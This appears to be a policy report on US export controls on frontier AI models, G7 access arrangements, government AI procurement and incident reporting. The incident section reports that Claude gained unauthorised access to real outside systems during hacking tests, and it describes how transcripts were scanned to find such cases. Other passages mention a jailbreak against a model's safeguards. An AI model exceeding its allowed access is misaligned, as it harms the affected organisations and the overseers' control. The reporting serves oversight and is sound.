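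Both depend on there being an export. Under American rules, a company can "export" technology by releasing it to a foreigner on American soil. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether answering a prompt is a release. A user sees the reply but never the model's weights, design or source code, and the department has long treated cloud computing as a service outside these controls. The department could answer that foreign laboratories can copy a model's abilities by training on its replies to huge numbers of questions, a practice known as distillation. But the rules do not treat giving a foreigner a finished program as a release, even though engineers can, with difficulty, reconstruct the source code from it.

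The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June. The department withdrew the order a week later, which made the case much less urgent.

Procedure was another weakness. Four members of Congress from both parties wrote to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked whether other models had the same ability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what would get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed the consultation and public notice process that the act requires for emerging technology. Kessler told the House committee in July that no interagency review had taken place and that "is informed" letters do not need one. He may be right about the letters, but that does not answer the members' question about emerging technology.

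Secrecy also made it harder to rule out a political motive. Trump had called Anthropic "radical left", and in February the Department of War had designated it a supply chain risk. Just Security reports speculation that the government was singling the company out.

### How the order ended

On 26 June Lutnick let a group of approved American organisations use Mythos 5 again. He withdrew the order entirely on 30 June, 18 days after it began, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts more harmless programming work than before. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

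Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three promises by Anthropic: to detect and address security risks proactively, to work with the government on protocols for current and future releases, and to report malicious activity. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Baran, 2026) reports that the department may require a licence again if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change. In its own, more specific account, Anthropic says it promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, a share of computing power for joint research, and prompt notice of significant jailbreaks.

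The resulting agreement between a government and a frontier developer carries a much stronger penalty than the White House accord, but it is less predictable. Spencer Fane notes that the letter sets no criteria for a new order and provides no notice, hearing or appeal. The Commerce Department decides what counts as a breach, and it could act without one if "circumstances change".

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google have begun drafting a scale for rating jailbreaks. It scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it requires and how easily others could find it. The Amazon technique would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's tests are right. Governments could agree to withdraw a model only if a jailbreak for it scores above a set level, but someone other than the developer should then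 do the scoring.

### The "trusted partners" scheme

Trump had used the phrase "trusted partners" ten days before the order against Anthropic, in his executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Under it, developers and the government choose together which partners get early access to "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of hacking ability. The stated purpose is to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. The executive order does not mention allied countries.

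At Evian, European officials tried to extend the idea to themselves. *G7 leaders discuss ‘trusted partners’ access for cutting-edge US AI models* (Rose, Rinke and Payne, 2026) reported, citing diplomatic sources, that a limited number of partners would be exempt from the ban on foreign users. Delegates raised this mainly with Lutnick, around the opening dinner. They had not settled whether the partners would be countries or companies. If France were a partner, its government might choose which French hospitals got a model, whereas a list of companies would leave that choice to the US government.

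The governments published no conditions. Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access* describes the proposal as access for those who agree to uses and oversight acceptable to the United States. This reasonably describes what Washington would want, but nobody agreed to it. The ban ended two weeks later, which left nothing to be exempt from and removed the Europeans' most immediate reason to press for an exemption.

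The American version went ahead. OpenAI said in June that it would limit new models to trusted partners at the government's request. In July, CNBC's sources said the government would now have to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and Daybreak, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. A White House official denied that the government approves releases and called participation voluntary. That denial is less reassuring given Kessler's testimony that month that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's route.

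In August, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify. By September, companies were competing for places, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* found the membership rules unclear.

By early December 2026 the United States had a trusted partner programme for companies, with unpublished rules, but there was no public sign of the scheme for allies discussed at Evian. Britain could again test unreleased models, though access for testing does not let a country use a model to defend its power grid. Allied organisations could still use models on general sale and apply to the companies' own programmes, but no agreement between governments guaranteed them a place.

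### Depending on another country's models

The benefits of restricting access justify vetting users, but not excluding all foreigners. Glasswing's partners had nine weeks to work on their systems before the public could use a model of that class, and even then the public version had strong safeguards. Limiting the number of users also makes distillation harder, because a laboratory needs accounts to query the model it wants to copy. But a ban by nationality shuts out legitimate users, such as a Dutch bank's security team, without stopping American criminals.

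Rivals also shorten the time gained by restricting a model. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on the day CNBC reported the new approval process, and the model matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one benchmark. David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, warned that the rest of the world would not follow American rules. But Kimi K3 was still worse at hacking than the leading American models, so restricting those models gave some time to strengthen cyber defences.

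Much of the harm from restricting access falls on allies. In mid-June no European bank had access to Mythos, although security experts thought it could greatly speed up attacks on banks' systems. Ursula von der Leyen pointed out at the Evian lunch that European and American financial systems are interconnected, so a successful attack on a bank in Frankfurt could cause losses in New York. This is probably the Europeans' best argument, because it appeals to American interests.

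The other drawback is that a foreign government can interrupt services an ally relies on. Zach Meyers of CERRE, a think tank in Brussels, said the June order showed that Europe or Canada could end up "in an extremely vulnerable position", according to WOKV's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026). American officials restored access within three weeks, and allies have accepted similar dependence on American chips and cloud services for years, but a hospital cannot plan for losing access on a Friday evening without an explanation.

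Allies also have bargaining power. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reports that in late June, while the restrictions were in force, the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and other materials for AI. They could have asked for guaranteed access to models in return. A useful guarantee would include advance notice of restrictions except in emergencies, written reasons given to officials with security clearance, a review within two weeks and an exemption for people defending hospitals, banks and power grids.

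Without such a guarantee, customers can protect themselves a little through continuity clauses. Spencer Fane recommends that contracts say what happens if a government order makes a model unavailable. The supplier would have to tell customers promptly about any pending or threatened order, reduce its fees, help them move to another model and eventually let them end the contract. Customers could also require suppliers that build products on one model to prove in advance that they can switch to a substitute.

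These clauses reduce the damage but cannot keep the model running. Advance notice may help little when the supplier itself gets only 90 minutes' warning. The duty to prepare a substitute is the most useful part, provided the customer tests the substitute. In June Anthropic's older models stayed available, so a customer that had already tested one of them on its work could have continued at lower quality. If the order had applied to the whole company, the customer would have needed a different supplier.

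Domestic models are a more lasting solution. Alongside the new French funding, the EU is building "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training and running advanced models. Al Majalla points out that Europe would still need advanced chips, most likely from the American company Nvidia or from supply chains that run through Taiwan. It would also need cheap energy and a great deal of money. Still, depending on foreign chips is less risky than depending on foreign models. An American order could stop the next delivery, but installed chips would keep working, whereas access to a model on Anthropic's servers can end the same evening.

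For summarising records or answering routine questions, a domestic model that no foreign government can switch off may be a better choice than a somewhat stronger foreign one. Defending a network is different, because attackers may have the best model available. Aidan Gomez of Cohere told the leaders at Evian that democracies should aim to produce the second most capable AI as well as the most capable. Until they do, G7+ governments should run everyday services on models they can replace, and should negotiate with Washington over access for the few uses, mainly cyber defence, that require a frontier model.

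## Bringing AI into public services and the economy

Most adoption agreements concern everyday services, such as answering questions about benefits or summarising case files. Companies offer low prices, engineers or training, and governments offer a large group of new users. At Kananaskis in 2025, the G7 leaders asked their network of government experts to ensure that AI in government has "measurable and real benefits". This is a reasonable standard, but few of the published agreements include any way to measure a benefit.

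### What each side promised

The American arrangements are the most commercial. The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates purchases for federal agencies, and its OneGov programme seeks a single discount for the whole government. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offered their AI assistants for a dollar or less. According to GSA, agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase.

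These introductory offers are now ending. *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* (Will, 2026) reports that OpenAI has replaced its price of $1 per agency with a half-price rate that lasts until the end of 2028. Agencies pay for each token, a small unit of text that the model reads or writes, with no access fee or minimum spend. The deal includes training and is also open to state, local and tribal governments. In October, Anthropic replaced its $1 offer with a 40% discount, despite its legal battle with the Pentagon (Wilkinson, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google has kept its price of $0.47 per agency and extended the offer twice, most recently to 28 February 2027 (Will, 2026, *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). California made its own deal in June for Claude at half price (Collins, 2026, *California government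 will get half price Claude AI*).

OpenAI says more than a million government employees already had access to ChatGPT under the earlier agreements. GSA credits the AI deals with saving $1.4 billion, or about $400 for each of 3.5 million federal employees. If GSA measured this against list prices, it counted discounts on licences that agencies might never have bought at full price. The savings figure also doesn't measure whether public services have improved, such as whether veterans' claims are processed faster.

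Britain has signed legally non-binding memoranda with several companies. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company "may offer" engineers to government departments and "will seek to" develop a version of its Gemini model based on England's national curriculum. The firmest promise is that British scientists "will receive priority access" to the company's research tools, including AlphaGenome for genetics and WeatherNext for forecasting. The memorandum lasts 36 months and involves no money. The government did not promise to buy anything, and the parties agreed that signing would not affect Google's chances in future tenders.

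The terms with OpenAI are looser. In DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to look for uses of AI across government and to explore investment in computing infrastructure. Eight months later, a freedom of information request had found no trials under the memorandum, according to Claw Times's summary of reporting by *The Guardian*. OpenAI also had "nothing to share" about Stargate UK, a plan to install up to 8,000 Nvidia chips in Britain. DSIT said it was pleased with progress and pointed to OpenAI's work with AISI.

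In October 2025 the Ministry of Justice agreed to provide ChatGPT to about 2,500 of its staff. When an MP asked whether the government had agreed "specific, measurable deliverables" with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, gave examples of projects but no measures. His answer is in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

One of Narayan's examples was an assistant that Anthropic is developing for GOV.UK, the government's website. It follows a February 2025 memorandum on using Claude to improve access to public services, described in ITPro's *UK government signs up Anthropic to improve public services*. The assistant will start by helping job seekers find training and check which benefits they can claim. Kurrant's *Britain bets big on AI transformation* reports that Anthropic's engineers are to work beside government developers until the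 government can maintain the system alone. This promise is useful because an official can test it by asking the government team to fix a fault without Anthropic's help.

Canada signed a memorandum with Cohere, its largest developer of language models, in August 2025. The two agreed to look for places where AI could improve the public service. Canada had separately promised up to C$240 million in December 2024 to help Cohere buy computing capacity in the country. Cohere and Britain signed a similar agreement, the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Cohere on AI opportunities* (2025), in which both sides "commit to exploring opportunities".

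Japan's Digital Agency built its own internal AI service, Gennai, and about four in five of the agency's staff used it in its first three months. The agency then agreed with OpenAI in October 2025 to offer the company's models through Gennai. OpenAI also said it was working towards the security certification that Japan requires of government cloud services. Because the agency owns the service its staff use, it can change the underlying model without retraining everyone.

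| Agreement | Company's offer | Government's offer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| US and OpenAI | Half-price use to the end of 2028, training | A simple route to agencies, with no promise to buy | More than a million users under the earlier deals |
| UK and Google DeepMind | Priority access to science tools, possible engineers, a model for schools | Joint work, with no money or advantage in tenders | Ministers have given no measures |
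| UK and Anthropic | Engineers for a GOV.UK assistant | Government developers to work with them | An assistant in development in March 2026 |
| Canada and Cohere | Help in finding uses for AI | Cooperation; up to C$240 million for computing, promised separately in December 2024 | Unclear |
| Japan and OpenAI | Models for Gennai, work on security certification | Access to government staff through its own service | Staff use OpenAI's models through Gennai |

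The American deals are the most specific because they set a price. But setting a price does not commit anyone to improving a service, so the agency using the product has to find out whether it helps.

### From pilot to wide use

Suppose a housing benefit agency wants an AI assistant to draft its caseworkers' replies to claimants. This is a good first task because the agency can count the letters, time them and check each one before it goes out. A goal like "making caseworkers more efficient" would be a poor choice, since almost any result could count as success.

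For about two months before the licences arrive, the agency records the time each letter takes, the size of the backlog, and the share of letters with a wrong amount or deadline. It can't collect these figures later, because by then the staff will have changed how they work.

Next, the agency needs a comparison group. Comparing volunteers with everyone else would be misleading, because people who ask for an AI assistant tend to be keener on it, and often better with computers, than those who don't. If the agency has 300 licences, it can assign them by lottery and compare the caseworkers who get one with the 300 still waiting. Those who wait lose little, because they get the assistant later if it works.

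The agency should also check that the groups are large enough. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% level of significance, each group needs roughly

*n* = 16 × (*s* ÷ *d*)²

people, where *s* is the standard deviation of caseworkers' average times and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. If *s* is 12 minutes per letter and the agency wants to detect a saving of 3 minutes, it needs 256 people in each group, so 300 is enough. With 30 in each group, it would probably miss the saving.

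Experienced caseworkers then grade a sample of letters from both groups without knowing which ones the assistant drafted. They should report the results separately for different kinds of claimant. If the assistant gets 95% of letters right overall and one claimant in ten writes in a second language, it could be right for 80% of those claimants and almost 97% of everyone else. An agency that looked only at the average would miss this difference, and might extend the assistant to every office and mislead the people least able to spot a mistake.

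One named official should be responsible for the pilot and have the power to switch the assistant off. The agency should write down in advance what would lead that official to pause the assistant or end the pilot, because people will find reasons to continue once a minister has announced a success. For example, the official could pause the assistant if more than 2% of the sampled letters contain a wrong amount or deadline, and end the pilot if caseworkers are saving less than 3 minutes per letter after twelve weeks.

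The agency needs to rehearse its exit plan. For one day, the caseworkers could write letters without the assistant or use a second company's model. This would show whether they still know how to do the work and whether the agency's instructions and records function outside the first supplier's system.

If the pilot succeeds, the agency should expand one office at a time and keep measuring, because offices differ and the supplier will probably update the model. The agency can test each new version on a fixed set of old letters with agreed correct answers before caseworkers use it.

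Other governments can reuse this work if the agency shares it. At Kananaskis, the G7 leaders promised a roadmap for scaling up successful projects and a catalogue of open-source tools that members could share. The catalogue would be more useful if it included failed pilots, because an agency in Rome could then avoid repeating a mistake made in Ottawa.

### How much time AI saves

Britain ran the best-known government trial at the end of 2024. Its Government Digital Service gave 20,000 civil servants in 12 organisations Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office programs. In a survey, users estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% did not want to go back to working without it. But the trial had no comparison group to check the estimated time savings against.

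The Department for Business and Trade evaluated its own 1,000 licences over the same three months and drew more cautious conclusions. It gave 70% of the licences to volunteers and the rest to staff picked at random. Evaluators surveyed users, asked some to keep diaries and watched small groups do set tasks with and without Copilot. People with Copilot summarised reports faster and better than those without it. They also wrote better emails, but only slightly faster. They made slides about seven minutes faster but to a lower standard, and analysed data in Excel more slowly and less accurately.

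The Excel result is the most informative because users had reported in their diaries that Copilot saved them time on data analysis. About 72% of users were satisfied with Copilot, but the evaluators found no robust evidence that time savings had made the department more productive. They had collected little data on that question.

The department's staff used Copilot an average of 1.14 times per working day. If civil servants elsewhere used it as rarely, each use would have had to save about 23 minutes to reach the 26 minutes a day they reported saving. Copilot could save that much time on a long report, but probably not on an email.

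The contrast is even sharper in schools. In Northern Ireland, teachers in a six-month pilot of Google's Gemini reported saving about ten hours a week. In England, the Education Endowment Foundation randomly assigned 259 science teachers in 68 schools to plan lessons either with ChatGPT or without generative AI. Teachers with ChatGPT spent 56 minutes a week on this planning, 25 minutes less than the others. A panel that did not know who had used ChatGPT saw no difference in the quality of the lesson materials. The English trial covered only one task, which explains part of the gap, but its randomised design makes it much better evidence.

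People can be wrong about whether a tool speeds them up. In a 2025 experiment by the research organisation METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, yet afterwards they thought it had made them 20% faster. Coding tools have improved so much since then that the slowdown is out of date, but the fact that the programmers misjudged their own speed is still a good reason to time the work.

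Savings from AI can be easier to verify when the task is narrow. In 2025 the British government used an AI tool called Consult to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry into themes. The tool took about two hours and cost £240, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. Checking accounted for most of the cost, but the total was still small compared with having people read every response.

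These trials all used older models, and newer ones could well save more time. Governments have been quicker to publish large forecasts than to test them. *Rewiring the state* (2026), by the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, criticises the British government for promoting a "supposed £45 billion annual productivity saving" from digitisation. For comparison, the British public sector spends about £26 billion a year on digital technology. The committee warns that such claims confuse and demoralise civil servants, and finds that the government's digital roadmap lacks overall measures of delivery.

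### What the saved minutes are worth

Minutes saved per day can be turned into an annual value, but the answer depends heavily on what people do with the time. Take a civil servant who works 220 days a year and costs the employer £30 an hour, including pension and other costs. One minute saved every day is worth

220 ÷ 60 × £30 = £110 a year.

Saving 26 minutes a day is worth £2,860 a year per civil servant. If the licence costs £300 a year and each civil servant spends 5 minutes a day checking the assistant's work, which costs £550 a year, the net benefit is £2,010 per person, or about £2 million for a department of 1,000.

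If only half the saved time goes into useful work, and the rest goes into longer breaks, slower work or unnecessary emails, the benefit halves while the cost of the licence and the checking stays the same.

| Time saved per day | Share put to use | Value of the time | Licence | Checking | Net benefit per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 minutes | All | £2,860 | £300 | £550 | £2,010 |
| 26 minutes | Half | £1,430 | £300 | £550 | £580 |
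| 10 minutes | Half | £550 | £300 | £550 | –£300 |

Halving the useful time cuts the net benefit by 71%. The department breaks even if staff use about 30% of the 26 minutes saved, or if they save 15.5 minutes a day and use half. In the last row, the tool saves everybody ten minutes a day, but the department loses £300,000 a year.

The figures for pay, licences and checking are illustrative, and a department should replace them with its own. It should also ask whether staff had already deducted checking time from their estimates, since subtracting it twice would understate the assistant's benefit. The treasury can spend the £2,010 only if the department pays for less overtime or hires fewer people. Otherwise the benefit has to come through shorter queues or better decisions, which the department has to measure.

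Managers can put more of the saved time to use by deciding in advance how staff will spend it. For instance, caseworkers who save an hour a week could take on a set number of cases from the backlog. Time saved a few minutes at a time is harder to use than a free afternoon, which is another reason to start with one large task.

### Helping small businesses

Small firms have to make the same calculations with less time. At their meeting in May 2026, the G7 digital ministers described AI adoption as "highly uneven" across and within their economies. They worked with the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, on a tool that helps small firms judge whether they have the skills and systems to use AI. They also endorsed shared terms for how open an AI model is, so that buyers can tell what a supplier means by "open".

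Britain has gone further by arranging discounts for small businesses. On 1 December it announced a partnership with 17 technology and finance firms (Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, *Up to 95% discounts offered through partnership to help small businesses*, 2026). BT will halve the price of an AI receptionist for six months, eBay will extend free access to ChatGPT Enterprise for participants in its programme, and Microsoft will provide free AI coaching. Visa's programme is meant to support more than 157,000 small businesses in Britain and Ireland over three years.

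The headline discount of 95% comes from Xero, which sells accounting software. It lasts six months, after which a firm that stays on the same plan will pay twenty times as much. The department also says small firms could gain up to three and a half weeks a year, citing research from Enterprise Nation, a business support network that helps deliver some of the offers. That estimate covers all kinds of basic digital technology, so it does not measure what AI adds.

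Free training has more lasting value than a short discount because the firm keeps the skills if it changes supplier. The government could test whether the coaching helps by offering some of it by lottery, then comparing sales and hours a year later between firms that were offered it and firms that weren't. The number of sign-ups would only measure demand for free coaching.

### Low prices and dependence

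An introductory price can be a fair way to let customers try a product, but it can also be used to make the product hard to leave. American purchasing rules call the second practice "buying-in", which means bidding below cost in the expectation of recovering the loss through later contracts. There is no public proof that an AI company has done this to a government. Still, FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* warned in August that "behavioral dependency" might lock in federal workers who had grown used to the tools. Staff build their routines around one assistant, and after a year the agency may be less able to do the work in other ways.

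Prices will jump again if the new American discounts lapse. An agency that now pays half price will pay twice as much for the same use, and one with a 40% discount will pay 67% more. In the worked example, doubling the licence cost to £600 would cut the net benefit from £580 to £280 if staff use half the time they save.

Paying by use avoids wasting money on idle licences but makes an agency's bill harder to predict. Wilkinson cites a warning from the research firm Gartner that suppliers are not open enough about how they count and charge for tokens. Tracy Woo of Forrester, another research firm, adds that a few heavy users can account for a disproportionate share of the cost. A long task by an AI agent can use far more tokens than a short question, and the employee who starts it may not see the price.

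A buyer can deal with most of this in the first contract, while several suppliers still want the business:

1. The supplier states the renewal price now, or limits any increase to a fixed percentage.
2. Each department has a monthly spending limit, with a warning at 70%, and the supplier provides a record of use that the department can check.
3. The agency can export its instructions, test questions and records in a common format at no charge.
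4. The supplier keeps the service running at the old price for six months after the contract ends, while the agency moves.

A supplier may ask for a higher starting price in return for the first term, and the agency should often accept, because it will then learn the real cost before its staff depend on the product. None of these terms helps much if only one company can do the job, so the agency also needs to keep a second model ready to use, as Japan's Gennai makes possible.

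Agreements with AI companies can also weaken competition for later contracts. The Commons committee found that Britain's public sector depends on a few large technology providers, such as Palantir, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, and called the government "worryingly comfortable" with this. A memorandum can add to that dependence even when it promises no contract. A company whose engineers have spent a year inside a ministry knows the ministry's systems better than any rival bidder, whatever the two sides agreed about fair tenders. The ministry can reduce this advantage by giving every bidder the technical documents from the joint work.

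Britain is also trying to create more suppliers. In August it opened the competition described in HM Treasury's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026), and in December ministers named the first two winners of a scheme for British AI companies (Cabinet Office, *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*, 2026). This may give future buyers more choice. But a British supplier can lock in a customer as easily as an American one, so contracts with both should have the same exit terms.

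A government can also avoid depending on one provider by using open-weight models, which it can download and run on its own computers. More than 230 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a letter in July arguing that such models help users in this way. Nvidia has an interest in this, since it gains customers for its chips when more organisations run their own models. The argument is sound for routine work, provided the agency has people who can run and secure the model.

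### Public data and secrecy

Public records are valuable to companies that train AI models, and people usually gave the state this information because they had to. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* criticises the lack of transparency about how AI systems in public services store and process personal data. Britain's memorandum with Google DeepMind bars the two sides from processing personal data together without a separate data-sharing agreement. This is a basic protection, but it leaves the important terms to the later agreement, where the public has to look for them.

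GSA officially proposed a detailed standard clause on 17 June, after a first draft in January (Holland & Knight, 2026). The government would own everything its staff enter into a language model and everything the model produces under the contract, defined together as "Data Inputs and Data Outputs" (quoted by Alston Privacy). The supplier would get only a limited, revocable licence to use the data during the contract, according to PolicyRisk's *GSA Seeks Input on AI Data Protection Regulations* (2026).

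The General Services Administration's (GSA) proposed AI data safeguards would not apply to a language model embedded in a common commercial product such as a word processor, according to Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026). Yet an embedded assistant may process more government documents than any separate chatbot. GSA should at least clarify how the exception applies to products like Copilot.

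Companies objected to other parts of the proposal. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 comments on it. Palantir, which runs other companies' models on its platform, called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for models it does not control. Nvidia argued that the clause would in effect exclude open models from government work, because the publisher of an open model might never receive any government data and could not meet the duties. If Nvidia is right, a clause meant to protect agencies would also deprive them of open models, which are one of their defences against dependence.

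Giving each duty to the company able to carry it out would meet both objections. Whoever runs the model should protect the data, keep it out of training and delete it at the end. The developer should document the model and its known faults. The contractor that assembles the service should test all of it, because the other two will not see the finished product.

Secrecy makes every other weakness in these agreements harder to find. The public learned that Britain had run no trials under its memorandum with OpenAI only after someone filed a request for information, and few taxpayers could find out what their government will pay when an AI discount ends. Suppliers can fairly keep some things private, such as security details and model designs, but the price, contract length, data rules and pilot results do not need the same protection. A contract can require the agency to publish all four within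 30 days of signing or of completing the evaluation, and can prevent the supplier from blocking the publication of bad results.

Governments may also want to keep their test methods secret. An earlier draft of GSA's clause would have let the agency test a supplier's system for bias, truthfulness and safety at any time without revealing how it did so, according to Subject to Inquiry's *GSA AI Procurement Rules Would Introduce New Disclosure and Use Rights Requirements* (2026). Keeping test questions hidden is as sensible here as in tests before release. But the draft would also have let GSA end a contract over "Unbiased AI Principles", a term that companies still found vague in the June version. Suppliers need to know the standard they have to meet, even if they never see the questions, and citizens need to know it to understand why an agency chose one model over another.

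## Reporting risks and incidents

A contract can oblige a public agency to publish what it pays for AI and whether the AI works, but the agency will still know little about how its supplier manages dangerous models or what has gone wrong in the supplier's laboratory. Companies disclose this in regular reports on how they manage risk, and in incident reports to an authority or the public when an AI system has caused harm or nearly did.

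### The Hiroshima code and its reporting framework

The main international system for regular reports came out of the G7's Hiroshima AI Process. Its code of conduct lists 11 actions for developers of advanced AI, including assessing risks throughout a model's life, watching for misuse after release, publishing what a model can and cannot do, protecting it from theft and helping people to recognise AI-generated content. On incidents, the code asks developers only to "work towards responsible information sharing and reporting", which sets no minimum for how much or how often they report.

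The OECD has run a reporting framework for the code since February 2025. OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* describes structured questions, based on the code's 11 actions, about subjects such as risk assessment, incident reporting and information sharing. Organisations write their own answers and can submit them at any time, and the OECD publishes them on its AI policy website. The OECD's next analysis will use reports received by 1 September 2026. Participation is voluntary, and no outside body audits the answers.

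Version 2.0 of the framework followed on 28 May 2026. The OECD (2026) revised the questions after a pilot and aimed the new version particularly at small and medium-sized firms. It is open to organisations that develop, deploy or supply AI systems. The G7 digital ministers commended the revision the next day and called the framework a key platform for making companies' approaches to risk more coherent.

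Nineteen organisations answered in April 2025. The number had reached 25 by 4 May 2026, according to CAIDP's *Hiroshima AI Process*, and 31 by October. As 春夏冬 points out, seven were Japanese in both the first and the latest count, so all the growth came from other countries. But the total is a poor measure of success, because only a handful of companies train frontier models. A dozen new reports from small software firms would reveal nothing about the models that worry governments most.

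Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code* names 13 companies that committed in February 2025 to take part, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Three important developers, Meta, Mistral and xAI, were not among them and did not publish reports in the first round, though they can still submit them. A government negotiating with Meta or xAI could ask for a Hiroshima report as a first step, since it would take the company little effort and rivals have already published theirs.

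### Comparing two companies' answers

The first version of the framework included a question on how an organisation defines and classifies AI risks. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported in the first round. In April 2025, each had its own classification system, set out in its safety framework.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What a level describes | The safeguards a model needs | How dangerous the model's abilities are |
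| Names of the levels | AI Safety Levels, numbered upwards | High and Critical |
| Areas with a threshold | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; automated AI research | Biological and chemical weapons; hacking; AI that improves itself |

OpenAI and Anthropic set similar thresholds for biological weapons, at roughly the point where a model would give real help to someone with basic technical training who wanted to make one. There was little to compare on hacking, because OpenAI had a threshold and Anthropic was still studying whether it needed one. Readers couldn't tell from these descriptions which company's models were safer, because the two could have applied even identical rules with very different care.

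The answers are therefore useful for comparing policies but not performance. To help compare performance, the OECD could ask each frontier developer how many incidents staff referred to senior managers in the past year, and how many days typically passed between an incident and its discovery. A small firm that builds on someone else's model would struggle to answer some of these questions, so the questions belong in an annex for frontier developers rather than in the main form, which the OECD has just simplified.

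### From detection to publication

An incident goes through up to six steps: detection, internal escalation, a first notice to an authority, a full report, sharing among governments, and publication. An agreement should set a time limit for each step and name the person responsible.

Incidents are hard to detect because a frontier developer's models produce far more records than its staff could read. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched for them, starting with about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) from tests of hacking ability. In three cases, Claude had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the open internet.

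That search missed some transcripts. Anthropic noticed them in August while compiling records to share with the research organisation METR, and found that they included a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million (about 2%) that the scan flagged. The company found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

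Anthropic deserves credit for making its mistake public. But an incident went unnoticed for about seven months, and it was discovered only because someone outside the company was going to receive the records. The wider search shows that a company can check almost everything, at least roughly, if software does most of the reading, so it is reasonable for a government to require routine searches.

An engineer who finds something odd needs to know whom to tell and must be able to report it without asking a manager who may want to launch on time. Many reporting deadlines start only when the company "determines" that an incident has happened, so a company can delay reporting by prolonging its internal discussion. Drafters can prevent this by starting the deadline period when any employee has good reason to suspect an incident.

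The first notice should be short, and the company should be free to correct it. A government that has to protect a power grid needs to know within hours which model was involved, which systems it reached and whether the company has stopped it. The cause can take weeks to find, so it belongs in the full report, along with the repair and any other models that might have the same fault.

Governments then need to decide which other governments to warn. If an American company's model finds a way into software that hospitals use in Canada and Italy, telling only the US government won't protect those hospitals. Publication should come last, because details of an unrepaired flaw help attackers, but it is still needed so that other developers know to check for the same fault.

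### What the law requires

As of early December 2026, three sets of rules have deadlines for reporting incidents with frontier models. The EU's deadlines apply through its code of practice, which Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
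|---|---|---|---|
| What a company reports | Serious harm to health, property or the environment; death; serious, lasting disruption of critical infrastructure; serious cybersecurity breaches; breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk | Much the same as California |
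| To whom | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| First deadline | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other cases | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Later reports | Updates at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident | No fixed schedule | No fixed schedule |

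The EU's rules cover more kinds of incident than New York's, though New York's 72-hour deadline looks stricter. If a foreign intelligence service stole the weights of a frontier model and nobody had yet come to harm, a signatory of the European code would have five days to report the theft. California would require a report only if the theft led to death or injury, and by then the state would have lost its best chance to prepare.

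The European system also produces a better full report. A company has to keep updating the AI Office until it resolves the incident, and then explain the cause. A Californian report needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the company was using the model internally. This is enough for a first notice, but too little for an official to learn how to prevent the next incident.

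California does better on regular reports. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. From 2027, the office will also publish an annual summary of incidents without identifying the companies. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance in the rest of the country and abroad. New York has already rewritten its act to follow California's definitions, so any gap in those definitions now exists in both states.

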